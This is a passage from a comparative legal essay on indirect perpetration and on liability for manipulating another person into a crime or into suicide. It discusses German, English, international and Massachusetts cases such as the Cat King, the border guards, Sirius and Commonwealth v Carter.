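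H and P met that description. They had invented the delusion, knowingly exploited it, and psychologically steered the planning of the attack. They had also used the close relationship between the three of them, which made it hard for R to escape their influence.

In the Cat King case, the BGH refused to rule out control just because the policeman was guilty. It also refused to infer control from the legal innocence of the boy whose uncle asked him to kill his mother. According to Eisele (2024), the courts tend to use a subjective theory to distinguish perpetrators from accessories, but for indirect perpetration they rely mainly on control and on what the person behind actually contributed. H set a short deadline, P supplied the knife, and both kept answering R's doubts until he gave in, whereas the uncle talked to the boy briefly and then left everything to him.

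The case is difficult because R understood so much. He knew that he was stabbing a woman, which woman she was, and that people would normally call it murder. His false belief was about the reason for doing it, so he seems rather like the hot-tempered husband who was lied to about his wife. But that husband knew he was breaking the law, whereas R thought the danger to mankind meant the prohibition did not apply, and H and P had worked to make him think so. That difference supports the judgment, but it is a narrow basis for a life sentence.

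### Can two people control the same crime?

Many scholars reject the idea of a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator" altogether. Under the responsibility principle (*Verantwortungsprinzip*), a person who is fully responsible for a crime cannot be the "other" through whom somebody else commits it. A student handout from Universität Tübingen (2025) lists Günther Jakobs among the supporters of this strict view, and Kretschmer shares it.

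Kretschmer argues from the structure of the Code. Joint perpetrators are equals who divide the work, so they can be said to share control. In indirect perpetration, a superior controls the act because the subordinate is not free. A court that convicts the intermediary as responsible has found that he was free enough to refuse. Kretschmer adds that calling H and P instigators would not have played down what they did, because the Code gives instigators the same range of sentences as perpetrators. He asks what cases are left for the rule that treats instigation as equally serious if judges keep moving the worst instigators into the category of perpetrators.

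The usual reply is that several people can hold control at once. R could have stopped the attack by staying at home, and H could have stopped it by telling him that she had made the Cat King up. Both statements are true, and a court can assert both without contradiction. Many writers, including Koch, approve of the result. It is also compatible with the wording of the Code, since the legislator knew about the disagreement and chose the phrase "through another" as a compromise to leave it open.

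The reply describes the events better, but Kretschmer is right that it makes court decisions harder to predict, because its rule depends on how intense the influence was in each case. Anyone can apply the rule that the person behind a guilty intermediary is an instigator.

The label also had a practical effect that had little to do with control. A German court can convict of murder only if the killing has one of several listed features, such as treachery or a base motive. The BGH noted that nobody could prove that H and P had intended the treacherous manner of the attack, which is slightly surprising because P had supplied the knife and advised R on the stabbing. They were guilty of attempted murder as perpetrators because of their own base motives. According to Kretschmer, they would have been liable as instigators only in connection with the lesser offence of manslaughter, because of how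 the BGH relates the two offences. That oddity is a reason to reform the law of murder rather than to widen indirect perpetration.

### Lies about the reason, the victim and the amount of harm

A responsible person can be mistaken about many things other than the law. German scholars sort these mistakes by how close they are to the act.

A mistake about motive, like the hot-tempered husband's, is the furthest from innocent agency. Shakespeare's Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her knowing what he is doing. According to the BGH's survey, it is widely held that the person behind the act is not an indirect perpetrator in such a case, even if he caused the mistake. Some writers make an exception when he has the whole course of events "under control", but lying about the reason for the act will seldom give him that control.

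The majority view rests on what criminal law requires of people. Othello had a duty not to kill his wife whether or not she was faithful. The truth would have removed his wish to kill her, but he didn't need to know it to obey the law. Instigators also routinely give people reasons to commit crimes, and many of those reasons are false. Someone who hires a killer without intending to pay him has deceived the killer about his reason for killing, yet nobody would call the killer an innocent instrument. If every such lie turned an instigator into a perpetrator, few people who lie to instigate a crime would still count as instigators.

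James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and historian of English criminal law, was even more lenient towards lies that give someone a motive for a crime. He thought that Iago would not have been an accessory to Desdemona's murder if he had only slandered her, but that he became one by advising Othello to strangle her in her bed instead of poisoning her. Modern lawyers may find this too generous, since Iago meant his lies to lead to violence. But Stephen's distinction between giving someone a motive and urging him to act on it still matters when the speaker's purpose is less obvious than Iago's.

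A mistake about the victim's identity is closer to the act itself. The standard example is named after the criminal lawyer Alexander Graf zu Dohna. A learns that B is lying in wait to shoot him. A sends his own enemy C there, and B shoots C, believing C to be A. B is guilty of an intentional killing, because he meant to kill the person in front of him and did so. The law protects C's life as much as A's, so B's mistake about who that person was makes no difference to his guilt.

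Claus Roxin considers A an indirect perpetrator because, although B understands that he is killing a human being, only A understands the concrete meaning of the shot, which is that C will die. Jakobs and other scholars, probably the majority, reply that B's mistake is legally irrelevant, so A cannot control B through it.

If they are right, it is hard to classify A's role. An instigator has to bring about the other person's decision to commit the crime, and B had already decided to shoot the man who came along. A may then be only a helper, and German law sets a lower sentencing range for helpers than for perpetrators and instigators. That seems too lenient for the man who chose the victim, since B had no quarrel with C and would never have harmed him without A. Roxin's account is more convincing on this point.

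The intermediary may also be wrong about how much harm he is doing. Suppose A wants to ruin a collector and persuades B to slash one of the collector's paintings, telling B it is a cheap copy when it is an original worth millions. B is guilty of criminal damage whatever the painting is worth. Roxin would again treat A as a perpetrator, because B does not know how much harm he is doing. Supporters of the responsibility principle would call A an instigator, because B knows everything the offence requires him to know.

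The disagreement largely disappears if the hidden harm belongs to a more serious offence. Even a strict theorist can treat the superior who lied about the poisoned bombs as the perpetrator of that war crime, because the pilot is not guilty of it, though he may be guilty of something else. The outcome therefore depends partly on how the legislator happened to separate one offence from another. If a statute made destroying valuable works of art a separate crime, B would be an innocent agent for that crime, even though he and A had acted in the same way.

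### Control through an organisation

In 1963 Roxin proposed a form of control that does not require the intermediary to be mistaken. He was thinking of people like Adolf Eichmann, who had organised mass murder from an office and whose subordinates knew what they were doing. Roxin argued that someone who commands an apparatus of power can rely on it to carry out his orders, because if one subordinate refuses, another will take his place. Since he does not depend on any one subordinate's decision, he controls the crime even if the subordinate who commits it is fully responsible.

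Kretschmer lists the conditions that scholars usually set. The person behind the crime must have authority to give orders within a hierarchy, the people who carry out the orders must be interchangeable, and the organisation must operate outside the law. Some writers add that belonging to the organisation must make its members unusually ready to commit the crime.

The BGH took up the theory in its 1994 judgment on East Germany's National Defence Council, whose decisions the defence minister needed before he could issue the yearly border orders. Three of its members were on trial for the deaths of seven people who had tried to flee to the West between 1971 and 1989. Mines had killed five, and border guards had shot the other two. One was a 20-year-old man who tried to climb the Berlin Wall with a ladder in December 1984. He bled to death after being refused medical help. The guards' superiors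 praised them for stopping him and complained only about how much ammunition they had used.

The regional court in Berlin had convicted two of the defendants of instigating manslaughter and the third of assisting it. It reasoned that none of them had control, because the guard at the border decided whether and how to shoot, and officers could have switched off the mines. The BGH convicted all three of committing manslaughter through others. It increased the third defendant's sentence and left the other two unchanged.

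The BGH accepted that someone who acts without any mistake and with full responsibility is not normally another person's instrument. But it recognised an exception where someone behind the scenes uses an organisation in which his orders set off a regular procedure, so that his contribution leads almost automatically to the crime. He must know this, exploit the subordinates' unconditional readiness to act, and want the result as his own. The judges said that such a person often has more control over events than someone who works through a deceived or insane individual, whose behaviour is harder to predict. They also thought that responsibility in these cases often grows with distance from the scene of the crime.

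This comparison is the court's best argument. A poisoner who relies on a single nurse can fail because she leaves the bottle on the mantelpiece, whereas the Defence Council did not depend on any single guard. But the lower court's point is still partly right. The council could have found a substitute for the next shift, but only the guards on duty that night could shoot the man on the ladder, and they could have aimed to miss.

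Supporters of the responsibility principle have looked for other ways to convict the leaders. Some treat the leader and the subordinate as joint perpetrators, but Roxin objects that the two make no common plan and that belonging to the same organisation is not one. Kretschmer would accept convicting the leaders as instigators, since instigators face the same range of sentences as perpetrators. He acknowledges that it can be hard to prove which order led which subordinate to act, but he does not think this difficulty should decide what counts as perpetration.

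Most German scholars accept Roxin's theory for criminal regimes and the mafia, but reject the BGH's extension of it to companies in the same judgment. Kretschmer argues that an employee of a lawful business is legally expected to refuse a criminal instruction and report it, and that employment law protects her if she does. A manager therefore cannot count on automatic obedience as a dictator can. This argument fits a company that works as it should, but it fits less well where the whole management rewards fraud and drives out anyone who objects.

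The BGH also mentioned someone who uses an unlawful state apparatus for his own purposes without belonging to it. It had in mind an earlier case in which a person's true report to the authorities led to an unlawful death sentence that the state never carried out. The court had treated the informer as attempting to kill through the judges, who were themselves acting unlawfully. A person can thus be an indirect perpetrator by telling the truth, if he knows what the listener will do with it.

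### The theory in international courts

In 2009 Peru's supreme court used Roxin's theory to convict former president Alberto Fujimori. It held that the theory can apply even if only part of the state, such as the army or the secret service, has abandoned the law.

The Rome Statute seems to fit the theory well, since its wording does not require the intermediary to be innocent. In 2008 judges of the International Criminal Court relied on control over an organisation when they confirmed charges against two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. Such control was hard to prove at trial. The court acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012, and in 2014 it convicted Katanga only of contributing to a group's crimes, because the evidence did not establish that he controlled the militia. But in 2021 it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, of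 committing many of his crimes through the soldiers under him.

Some of the court's judges objected. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, Judge Adrian Fulford argued in 2012 that German lawyers need a sharp line between perpetrators and accessories because the distinction can determine the range of sentences, but that it has no such effect under the Rome Statute. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert argued later that year that the Statute refers to a crime committed through a person, and that replacing the person with an organisation weakened the requirement that the accused have influenced the individual who committed the crime. Her objection is strongest for loosely organised militias, whose members may obey out of loyalty or for loot and may leave when they like.

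### Semi-innocent agents in English law

When an intermediary is partly guilty, English lawyers ask how serious an offence the person behind them committed. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, takes his main example from *Oliver Twist*. Fagin, who runs a gang of thieves, tells the violent Bill Sikes something about Sikes's companion Nancy that enrages him, and Sikes beats her to death. What Fagin says is true, unlike Iago's story about Desdemona. If Sikes was provoked, English law at the time would have reduced his crime from murder to manslaughter, but Fagin was calm and had no such excuse. Alldridge calls a person in Sikes's position a semi-innocent agent.

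For some years English law let an instigator benefit from the intermediary's lesser guilt. In *Richards* (1973) a woman arranged for two men to beat up her husband, and they hurt him less than she had intended. The trial court convicted the men of unlawful wounding and Mrs Richards of the graver offence of wounding with intent to cause serious harm. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to the men's offence but left her sentence unchanged. Glanville Williams thought reducing the conviction was unreasonable, arguing that if a person can act through someone wholly innocent, she should also be able to act through someone partly innocent.

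The House of Lords overruled *Richards* in *Howe* (1987). One defendant, Burke, had shot a man at the urging of another, Clarkson, and said that the gun had gone off by accident. The trial judge had told the jury that they could not convict Clarkson of murder if Burke was guilty only of manslaughter. The Lords rejected that limit, holding that if Clarkson intended the death and it happened, he could be guilty of murder even if Burke's crime was reduced "for some reason special to himself".

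Alldridge accepts this result for Sikes but thinks the Lords applied it to two quite different situations. A provoked killer intends to kill, so the killing is a murder in every respect except for an excuse that belongs to him alone, and Fagin can be an accessory to it. If Burke's gun really went off by accident, there was no murder for Clarkson to be an accessory to. Alldridge would instead convict Clarkson as the perpetrator, because Clarkson sent out an armed man to have the victim killed, and Burke made no deliberate choice to kill that could break the chain of causation.

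He rejects Williams's answer to *Richards* for the same reason. The two men did not intend serious harm, so they did not commit the graver offence, and it would be untrue to say that Mrs Richards had procured it. He would have convicted her of inciting it. In *Innocent Agency and Causation*, Williams (1992) replied to Alldridge's wider attack on innocent agency. Parliament has since replaced provocation with a defence called loss of control. Under the 2009 statute, one person's use of that defence does not affect whether the killing was murder for anyone else.

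English courts have had little need for the concept of a perpetrator behind the perpetrator, because a statute of 1861 lets them punish an accessory as a principal offender. They would probably have treated H and P as accessories to R's attempted murder, because R's mistake about the law would not have excused him.

The table shows the likely verdict on the person behind the intermediary, assuming he intended the harm. The Rome Statute's wording would allow the International Criminal Court to treat him as a perpetrator in every row if he had control, but the court's judges have developed the idea mainly for organisations.

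| What the intermediary got wrong | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for acting (Othello) | Instigator, on the usual view | Accessory, and to murder even if the killer's own crime is only manslaughter |
| The victim's identity (Dohna's case) | Disputed: perpetrator for Roxin; instigator or helper for his opponents | Probably an accessory |
| The amount of harm, within one offence (the painting) | Disputed: perpetrator for Roxin; instigator under the responsibility principle | Accessory |
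| A fact that makes the offence graver (the poisoned bombs) | Perpetrator of the graver offence | Perpetrator of the graver offence if he caused the result; otherwise disputed |
| Whether the law permits the act, when he should have known better (the Cat King) | Perpetrator for the BGH if he created the mistake and steered events; instigator under the responsibility principle | Accessory, unless the intermediary was legally insane |
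| Nothing, but he belonged to a criminal apparatus (the border guards) | Perpetrator for the BGH and most scholars | Accessory |

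## When the person who acts is the one harmed

In the Cat King case, nobody doubted that stabbing the woman was a crime, and the judges argued only about who had committed it. If the person who acts harms only himself, there may be no crime. In German law, someone who freely takes his own life commits no homicide offence. Anyone who persuades or helps him, even for selfish reasons, commits none either, because there is no offence to take part in.

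A person who brings about another's suicide is therefore either guilty of killing or not guilty of homicide, and courts cannot convict him of instigation instead. The outcome depends on whether the victim decided freely. If not, German judges may call the victim a "tool against himself" and treat the other person as having killed him through the victim's own act.

Other countries partly avoid this all-or-nothing choice with a separate offence. Swiss law punishes anyone who, for selfish reasons, leads another person to suicide or helps them. England punishes encouraging or assisting suicide whatever the reason. Germany banned organised assistance for a few years, but its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in February 2020 and recognised a right to take one's own life.

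### Deceived about dying, or about the reason for it

In July 1983 the BGH decided the Sirius case. A man had convinced a woman who trusted him completely that he came from the star Sirius. He told her that she could leave her present life, wake up in a better body and eventually live on at Sirius if she did something that he expected to kill her. He wanted the life insurance money. She did as he said but survived. Reuß (2017) quotes the legal question, which was how to distinguish a punishable killing from unpunished participation in a suicide when deception has led the person to act.

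The judges upheld the man's conviction for attempted murder. The woman knew that she was doing something dangerous, but she did not want to die. The man had made her believe that she would go on living as a human being on earth in a different body, not that she would die and go to heaven, and so he had hidden from her that her life would end. Her position was close to that of someone who unknowingly eats a poisoned meal.

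A believer who expects to go to heaven knows that her earthly life will end, even if she is wrong about what follows. The Sirius case is therefore usually taken to distinguish people deceived about whether they will die from people deceived about their reasons for dying.

Two years later the BGH considered a case in which the victim was on the other side of that line. *Über Wesen und Grenze mittelbarer Täterschaft* (Erkens, 2009) describes a woman who had been having an affair for years and had come to regard her husband as a nuisance. He knew about the affair and was depressed, but he loved her and would not leave. Late one evening she suggested that they die together. He agreed, saying that then they would always be together. She did not intend to die, and only he died.

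The regional court in Braunschweig convicted her of murder because she had faked her own wish to die. The BGH upheld the verdict but did not decide whether that lie alone would have been enough. It relied instead on her control over the whole evening. She had picked a moment when he was low, pressed him to act at once so that he could not think calmly, and decided every important detail herself.

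Erkens would have acquitted her because the husband knew that he was ending his life, and the law of homicide protects life whatever someone's reasons for giving it up. If a lie about a wife's intentions can turn her husband into a tool, Erkens asks why a lie about the world economy, or about the relegation of his favourite football team, cannot. He also finds it inconsistent that such a lie should give the liar control over a suicide, when someone who invents a reason for Othello to kill Desdemona is at most an instigator.

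Supporters of the conviction reply that Othello is still prohibited from killing even when he is given a false motive, whereas no such prohibition applies to a person who causes his own death. Erkens answers that fear of a certain and painful death must deter a person at least as strongly as the mere possibility of punishment.

That may be good psychology, but it does not fully answer the argument. The husband was entitled to decide for his own reasons whether to go on living, so his wife took something from him when she falsified those reasons. Erkens makes a stronger point when he asks where liability for such lies would stop, which the judges did not say in 1985. He would rather parliament created an offence like the Swiss one than have courts stretch indirect perpetration to reach people who deserve punishment.

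### What makes a decision to die free

German scholars have proposed two ways of deciding whether a suicide was free. The first, which Erkens prefers, is to suppose that the victim had harmed somebody else. If he would have been excused because he was a child, insane or under a very serious threat, or if he did not know what he was doing, his suicide was unfree. The second is to suppose that he had asked another person to kill him. If the law would not have treated the request as serious and free of defects, his suicide was unfree. The second approach makes more people liable, because a lie or threat that would not excuse a crime can still invalidate consent.

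The BGH has not formally chosen between them, but the conditions it sets are much closer to the second. The person must:

- have the natural capacity to understand and judge what he is doing, which an acute mental disorder, intoxication or immaturity can take away;
- know the facts that matter to the decision, and be able to weigh the reasons for and against it realistically;
- be free from coercion, threats, deception and other improper influence capable of preventing or seriously impairing a considered decision;
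- have a wish to die that is lasting and firm, and not just the product of a passing depressive mood.

These conditions are hard to meet. The policeman in the Cat King case was responsible enough for the court to convict him of attempted murder. If H had told him that the Cat King wanted him to sacrifice himself, the same delusion would very probably have made his decision unfree.

### Eight hours on the telephone

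Six weeks after its ruling on the uncle and the boy, the BGH (2023) dealt with a defendant who had used pressure instead of deception (4 StR 81/23). He had little money and looked online for financially independent older men. In 2009 he befriended N., who was wealthy and about 30 years older. N. hid his homosexuality from the people around him, suffered from severe depression and hoped for a lasting partnership. He spent large sums on the defendant, and for a time his depression lifted. When N. became seriously ill in 2019, the defendant supported him and became the most important person in his life. N. eventually made him his sole heir.

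By the summer of 2021 N.'s money was almost gone. The two moved into a flat together, and the defendant increasingly found N. a burden. From January 2022 at the latest, the defendant insulted and hit N. and made him write documents to dictation. He forbade N. to contact his relatives in Switzerland and monitored his phone. When N. tried to leave the flat, the defendant held him back by force. N., now 77, sank into another severe depression, and the defendant could see it.

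On 22 February the defendant decided to drive N. to suicide. He rang N. from a holiday flat some 60 kilometres away and, for more than eight hours, humiliated him and repeatedly asked why he did not kill himself. By about six in the evening N. was trembling and begging him to stop. When a neighbour came to see N., the defendant told her over the phone that N. was gay, knowing how much this would hurt him. Later he demanded yet another written statement by three in the morning, and threatened to come back and knock N.'s teeth out if N. did not write it.

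The last call ended at 2.37, when the defendant realised that N. was going to give in. N. wrote a short farewell letter and tried to kill himself about forty minutes after the call, but his injuries were not life-threatening. The defendant rang him 13 times. When nobody answered, he assumed N. was dead and called the police so that he would look like a devoted friend.

The regional court in Paderborn convicted him of attempted manslaughter committed through N., and the BGH upheld the conviction. His ten-year total sentence also covered several other serious offences. Calling the police did not count as abandoning the attempt, because he was trying to cover up a death, not prevent one.

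The judges applied a two-part test, asking first whether N.'s decision was unfree. Because this was an attempt, they considered the situation as the defendant understood it, and he knew that N. could no longer decide freely. The depression and the weeks of abuse, which culminated in the phone call, had removed N.'s capacity for judgment. N.'s wish to die was not firm either. Although he had written a farewell letter, he had only given in to someone else's will.

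For a conviction, the victim's decision must be unfree, and the defendant must also have controlled the events leading to the suicide. Judges decide whether he did by weighing all the circumstances. In this case, the defendant had caused N. to make the decision and had increased the pressure until suicide seemed to N. the only way out. The threat about N.'s teeth concerned a document, not the suicide, but it wore him down further, and its deadline helped to set the time of the suicide. The judges did not think it mattered that the defendant was too far away to step in, or that he left the manner of the suicide to N.

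The same court had counted in the uncle's favour that he left the details to the boy. But the uncle then dropped out of contact, whereas the man on the telephone kept talking until he was sure.

Both parts of the test rest largely on the same facts in N.'s case, because the abuse that took away his freedom also steered him. They rest on different facts when a person is already ill or dependent before anybody tries to influence him. The BGH held that it is enough if the person behind the act recognises that the victim's decision is flawed and, by virtue of his superior knowledge or will, uses that flaw to bring the victim to suicide, even if he did not cause the flaw. He cannot defend himself by saying that the victim was emotionally dependent on him or unusually trusting, and it does not matter why he won that trust.

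In the Cat King case, the court spoke of people who deliberately create the other person's mistake, so this ruling goes further. It still fits the rest of the doctrine, because the headmaster who forged a test through his 11-year-old pupil also relied on something he had not caused, her age. The man on the telephone had caused much of N.'s condition himself, so his conviction hardly depended on the wider rule.

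### Two doctors

In July 2019 the BGH upheld the acquittal of a doctor who brought two women, aged 85 and 81, the means to end their lives. Because the women had decided freely, there was no crime for him to have taken part in. A year later, a psychiatrist cited a judgment issued the same day as that ruling when he certified that a patient could freely choose to die. In decision 4 StR 265/24, the BGH (2025) upheld the psychiatrist's manslaughter conviction and three-year sentence.

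The patient had paranoid schizophrenia and depression. He had stopped taking his medication and treated himself with something else, which damaged his eyes. Surgery restored his sight almost to normal by June 2020, but because of his illness he remained unshakeably convinced that he was going blind. He wrote to the psychiatrist on 1 July asking for a report that would persuade an association to help him die.

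When they met in August, the psychiatrist could detect no problem with the patient's sight and thought the patient was exaggerating. He did not say so, because he wanted to allow the patient "his view of things". He also knew of treatments that were likely to help. He nevertheless certified that the patient's judgment was fully intact, reasoning that the wish to die was understandable given the complaints the patient had described. He sought no second opinion because he expected other psychiatrists to disagree. On the day he dated the report, he offered to accompany the suicide himself, and he did so two weeks later.

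The BGH relied on what had led this particular man to decide to die: a delusion that he was going blind and a false belief that nobody could treat his mental illness. It did not say that people with schizophrenia can never decide freely to die. The psychiatrist knew that the man's illness was driving his decision. He thought the law might set a stricter test for a free decision than he did, and went ahead anyway.

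He had not caused the delusion or talked the patient into anything, so the judges had to base his control on other facts. They called him the central figure. He had used skills and access that the patient lacked, and had prepared everything so that only a small last step remained, which made it easier to overcome any hesitation. The patient had come to him for permission, so he could have stopped it all by refusing, but he stayed to the end. The judges accepted that he also felt pity but did not think this changed his role.

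The psychiatrist only failed to correct the patient's false belief about his eyes; he did not lie to him about them. But his control did not come from this silence, and if he had done nothing more than write the report, the judges would have had much less to base their decision on.

In decision 5 StR 520/24, the BGH (2025) upheld another three-year sentence, on a retired specialist in internal medicine. A 37-year-old woman with manic-depressive illness had found him online in June 2021. She refused to involve an assisted-dying organisation because she did not want to pay its fee or wait six months, and she refused a psychiatric assessment for the same reason. The doctor had no psychiatric training but trusted his own judgment. Her first suicide attempt, made with his help, failed, and a judge had her confined to a psychiatric ward.

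For about two weeks she swung between relief at having survived and the wish to die, sometimes several times a day. On 7 July she told the doctor that she wanted to return to life, and wished him well. The next day she apologised for the "endless back and forth" and asked for his help again. On the morning of 12 July, when she was due to leave hospital, she wrote to him that her survival was a sign that she should carry on. Twelve minutes later she was torn again. Minutes after that she asked whether he was free that day, and she died in the afternoon.

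The regional court in Berlin acquitted the doctor over the first attempt because it could not be sure that her decision had been unfree. It found three defects in her decision to make the second attempt. Her depression distorted her thinking so badly that she believed she had never been happy, although she had lived well for years. Her wish to die was not firm. The doctor had also lied to her. She was terrified that another attempt would fail and leave her injured, so he promised to make sure she died this time if necessary, though he never intended to do so.

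According to the BGH, that promise manipulated her decision, because the risk of failure had weighed heavily against trying again and the lie removed that concern. She knew that she would die, so on the Sirius distinction she was deceived only about the circumstances, yet the judges counted the lie against the doctor. Because it was one of three defects, they still have not said whether such a lie would be enough by itself.

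The doctor had also told a friend of hers not to call an ambulance, tried to send the rescuers away, argued before the judge for her release and agreed with her that she was beyond treatment. He supplied what she needed on the day and left her only the last step. His lawyers argued that he could not be the perpetrator because she performed the final act herself. The judges replied that this matters only when the decision is free. If it is not free, and the helper at least accepts that possibility, any influence he uses to steer events with the will of a perpetrator can be enough to make him one.

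This is a very broad formula, and the defence said it would make it impossible for doctors to help lawfully. The answer was that it only enforces the limits the constitution requires. That is fair here, since both doctors could have waited for an independent psychiatrist and chose not to. It would be less convincing for a doctor who had waited for one and was still wrong.

A much smaller mistake is enough for the person who dies to count as a tool than for a helper to count as one. In 2001 a 28-year-old man with severe muscular dystrophy got his carer, a 20-year-old with no special preparation, to put him in a situation in which he died. He told the carer that he had done it often before and that somebody would fetch him in the afternoon. The second statement was a lie, and the first may have been. The regional court in Hamburg acquitted the carer as the unknowing instrument of a suicide.

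The BGH (2003) set the acquittal aside and sent the case back for a new trial, mainly on the question of negligent killing. The carer had known exactly what he was doing and should have seen how dangerous it was for someone who could barely breathe, and a promise of later rescue did not change that. The decision fits a general pattern in which German courts ask more of people who endanger others than of people who harm themselves, though it seems harsh towards an overwhelmed young man.

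### The English rule on a free act

English judges approach such cases through causation. Kennedy, who gave Marco Bosque the heroin, could be guilty of manslaughter only if he had committed an unlawful and dangerous act that caused the death. The prosecution relied on an 1861 statute that makes it an offence to administer a noxious substance to someone, cause it to be administered, or cause someone to take it. The Court of Appeal had upheld the conviction, reasoning that the two men had carried out the injection together.

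In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* [2007] UKHL 38, the House of Lords disagreed. The injection was Bosque's own free and informed act, so Kennedy had neither administered the heroin nor caused Bosque to take it. The BGH restated in the carer's case that in Germany too, someone who merely enables another person to take a risk knowingly commits no homicide offence, unless he understands the risk better than the person taking it.

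*Kennedy* is not a suicide case, because Bosque wanted to take a drug and did not want to die. English prosecutors seldom need to extend homicide to cover suicide, because the Suicide Act 1961 makes encouraging or assisting suicide an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. But the judgment's exceptions for vulnerable people, duress and deception largely correspond to the German conditions for a free decision, and N. would probably have fallen within those exceptions. The clearest difference concerns the firmness of the decision, since the Lords never asked whether Bosque's wish for heroin was lasting or only a craving.

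### Commonwealth v Carter

Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide when Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in July 2014. He had a history of depression and had tried to kill himself before. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17, and they knew each other mostly through messages and phone calls. At first she urged him to get help, but in his last weeks she pressed him to go through with his plan and criticized him for delaying. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. Carter was on the phone with him and, according to a message she later sent to a friend, told him to go back. She did not call for help.

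In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts includes causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct. In his view, Roy had broken the chain of his own actions when he stopped, so the cause of death was Carter's instruction, which sent him back, rather than her earlier messages. The judge also held that, having put Roy in danger, she had a duty to get help. He sentenced her to two and a half years, with 15 months to be served. The state's highest court, which had allowed the charge to go ahead in 2016, upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v Carter* (2019).

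Her lawyers objected that Roy had caused his own death. He had planned and prepared for it, and he was alone, while she was miles away and could influence him only by speaking to him. Glanville Williams would have said that the decision was his, even though she urged him. The court answered that her pressure had overcome whatever will Roy had left to resist, and that a person need not be present to have that effect. It relied partly on a 1961 Massachusetts case about a husband who had taunted his suicidal wife and helped her prepare.

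That precedent is only partly helpful, because the husband did more than talk. The evidence against Carter was also thin on the decisive point, because nobody recorded the call and the instruction to go back is known only from her own message, although the court found enough other evidence to support it. The court's general answer is more convincing than the proof in this case. If Roy really had decided to live, and gave way only because someone he depended on ordered him to continue, his last act is hard to describe as free.

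The judges in Berlin and Massachusetts both gave great weight to hesitation. The Berlin court took the woman's wavering as a sign that her wish to die was not firm. The Massachusetts judge reasoned that once Roy retreated, Carter's next words became the cause of his death. But the two systems require different states of mind. An indirect perpetrator in Germany must intend the death, or at least accept it, and must know or accept that the decision is not free. Recklessness was enough in Massachusetts, so Carter could be convicted on a less serious state of mind, even though she influenced Roy only through words.

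The second main objection was based on freedom of speech, which companies have since invoked in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Carter's lawyers said that the court was punishing her for her words, under a common-law offence that nobody had written with speech in mind. The court replied that the constitution does not protect speech integral to a crime, that the state has a compelling interest in preserving life, and that it was punishing only reckless pressure strong enough to overpower a person's will to live. It had already said in 2016 that the case was not about someone who comforts or even helps a mature adult with a terminal illness.

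The first reply is close to circular. Suicide was not a crime, so Carter's words were not part of a separate offence and had to be the crime themselves. The Supreme Court of Minnesota had accepted this reasoning in 2014, in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and made false suicide pacts with strangers. The court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide and kept only the ban on assisting it.

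The second reply is stronger, because it describes a narrow kind of influence and gives a reason for punishing it. But that kind of influence may not stay so narrow. In 2022 the same Massachusetts court held, in *Kligler v Attorney General*, that manslaughter law can also apply to a doctor who prescribes lethal medication to a competent, terminally ill patient. Such a doctor supplies the means as well as advice, but no one has overpowered the patient's will. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Carter's case in January 2020, so the disagreement between the two states remains.

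## Choosing between accounts when the tests disagree

Judges and scholars give three main reasons for treating someone who never touched the victim as the one who harmed him: he caused the harm, the intermediary's act counts as his own, or he controlled what happened. On any of these accounts, Catherine Michael is a killer if the nurse believes her story and gives the dose. The accounts can give different answers about Fagin's young pickpockets, the policeman in the Cat King case, and an adviser who lies only about the reasons for an act. Philosophers ask a related question, whether a deceiver does the harm or only helps bring it about, and their answers do not always match the lawyers'.

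### Causing the harm

Sanford Kadish, an American criminal lawyer, worked out the causal account in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). *Accomplice Liability* (Capps 2020), a philosophy dissertation, states the account's central rule before arguing against it. This rule generalizes the default rule about free and informed acts. Under it, a person has not committed a crime by bringing about a result if another person's voluntary action lies in the causal chain. In Capps's example, Alice distracts Violet and pays Peter to move Violet's wallet into Alice's purse. Peter's voluntary act is the last link in the chain, so he is the thief and Alice is his accomplice. If Peter programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would still be the thief, because a drone does nothing voluntarily.

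On this account, the deceived nurse is in the same category as the drone. She voluntarily gives the baby a spoonful of what she thinks is medicine, but she does not voluntarily poison anyone, so her act does not break the causal chain from Michael's lie to the baby's death.

Kadish set out an argument for the rule while withholding judgment on it. His argument, like Williams's, is about blame. If a hired killer's act were merely the effect of an offer of money, it would be hard to blame the killer for it. *Finis for Novus Actus?* (Williams, 1989) begins with the extreme alternative, in which everyone has a duty to avoid leading others to cause harm. Under that duty, a novelist, a knife seller and a gossip might all have to answer for what a violent stranger did next.

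The rule fits some cases badly. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes *Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept. He survived in constant pain and with worsening disabilities. He moved to a medical facility in Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia. The doctors ended his life after satisfying themselves that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and lasting. The trial judge in England ruled that there was no murder case to answer, but the Court of Appeal held that the jury should decide whether the man's suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. It is hard to imagine a freer or better informed decision than his, yet the appeal judges did not treat it as decisive. The jury convicted Wallace only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

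The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the essay *Causing Voluntary Actions* that one person can cause another's free act. In his view, the more predictable a voluntary act is, the less reason there is to say that it breaks the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* builds on his criticism and says courts should consider a range of factors, not just whether the last person acted freely.

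Predictability helps to explain why the appeal judges wanted a jury to consider *Wallace*, but it doesn't distinguish perpetrators from instigators. Someone who offers a professional killer a large sum can be more confident of a death than Michael was when she gave laudanum to a nurse, who then left it on a mantelpiece. If predictability were the test, the person who hired the killer would more clearly be the perpetrator than Michael.

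Lanham, in *Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, looks instead at the size of the contribution. He argues that an instigator whose influence is dominant enough has caused the crime and is therefore a principal. This covers cases in which the intermediary is not an instrument. In *Scott v Shepherd*, a civil case of 1773, one man threw a firework at another, who threw it away from himself and injured a third. Lanham would not call the second man an agent or instrument, because he was not doing what the first man wanted, but the first man had still caused the injury. Dominance is a matter of degree, though, and an adviser who only talks will seldom dominate a listener who has the facts and is free to refuse.

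### Borrowing the agent's act

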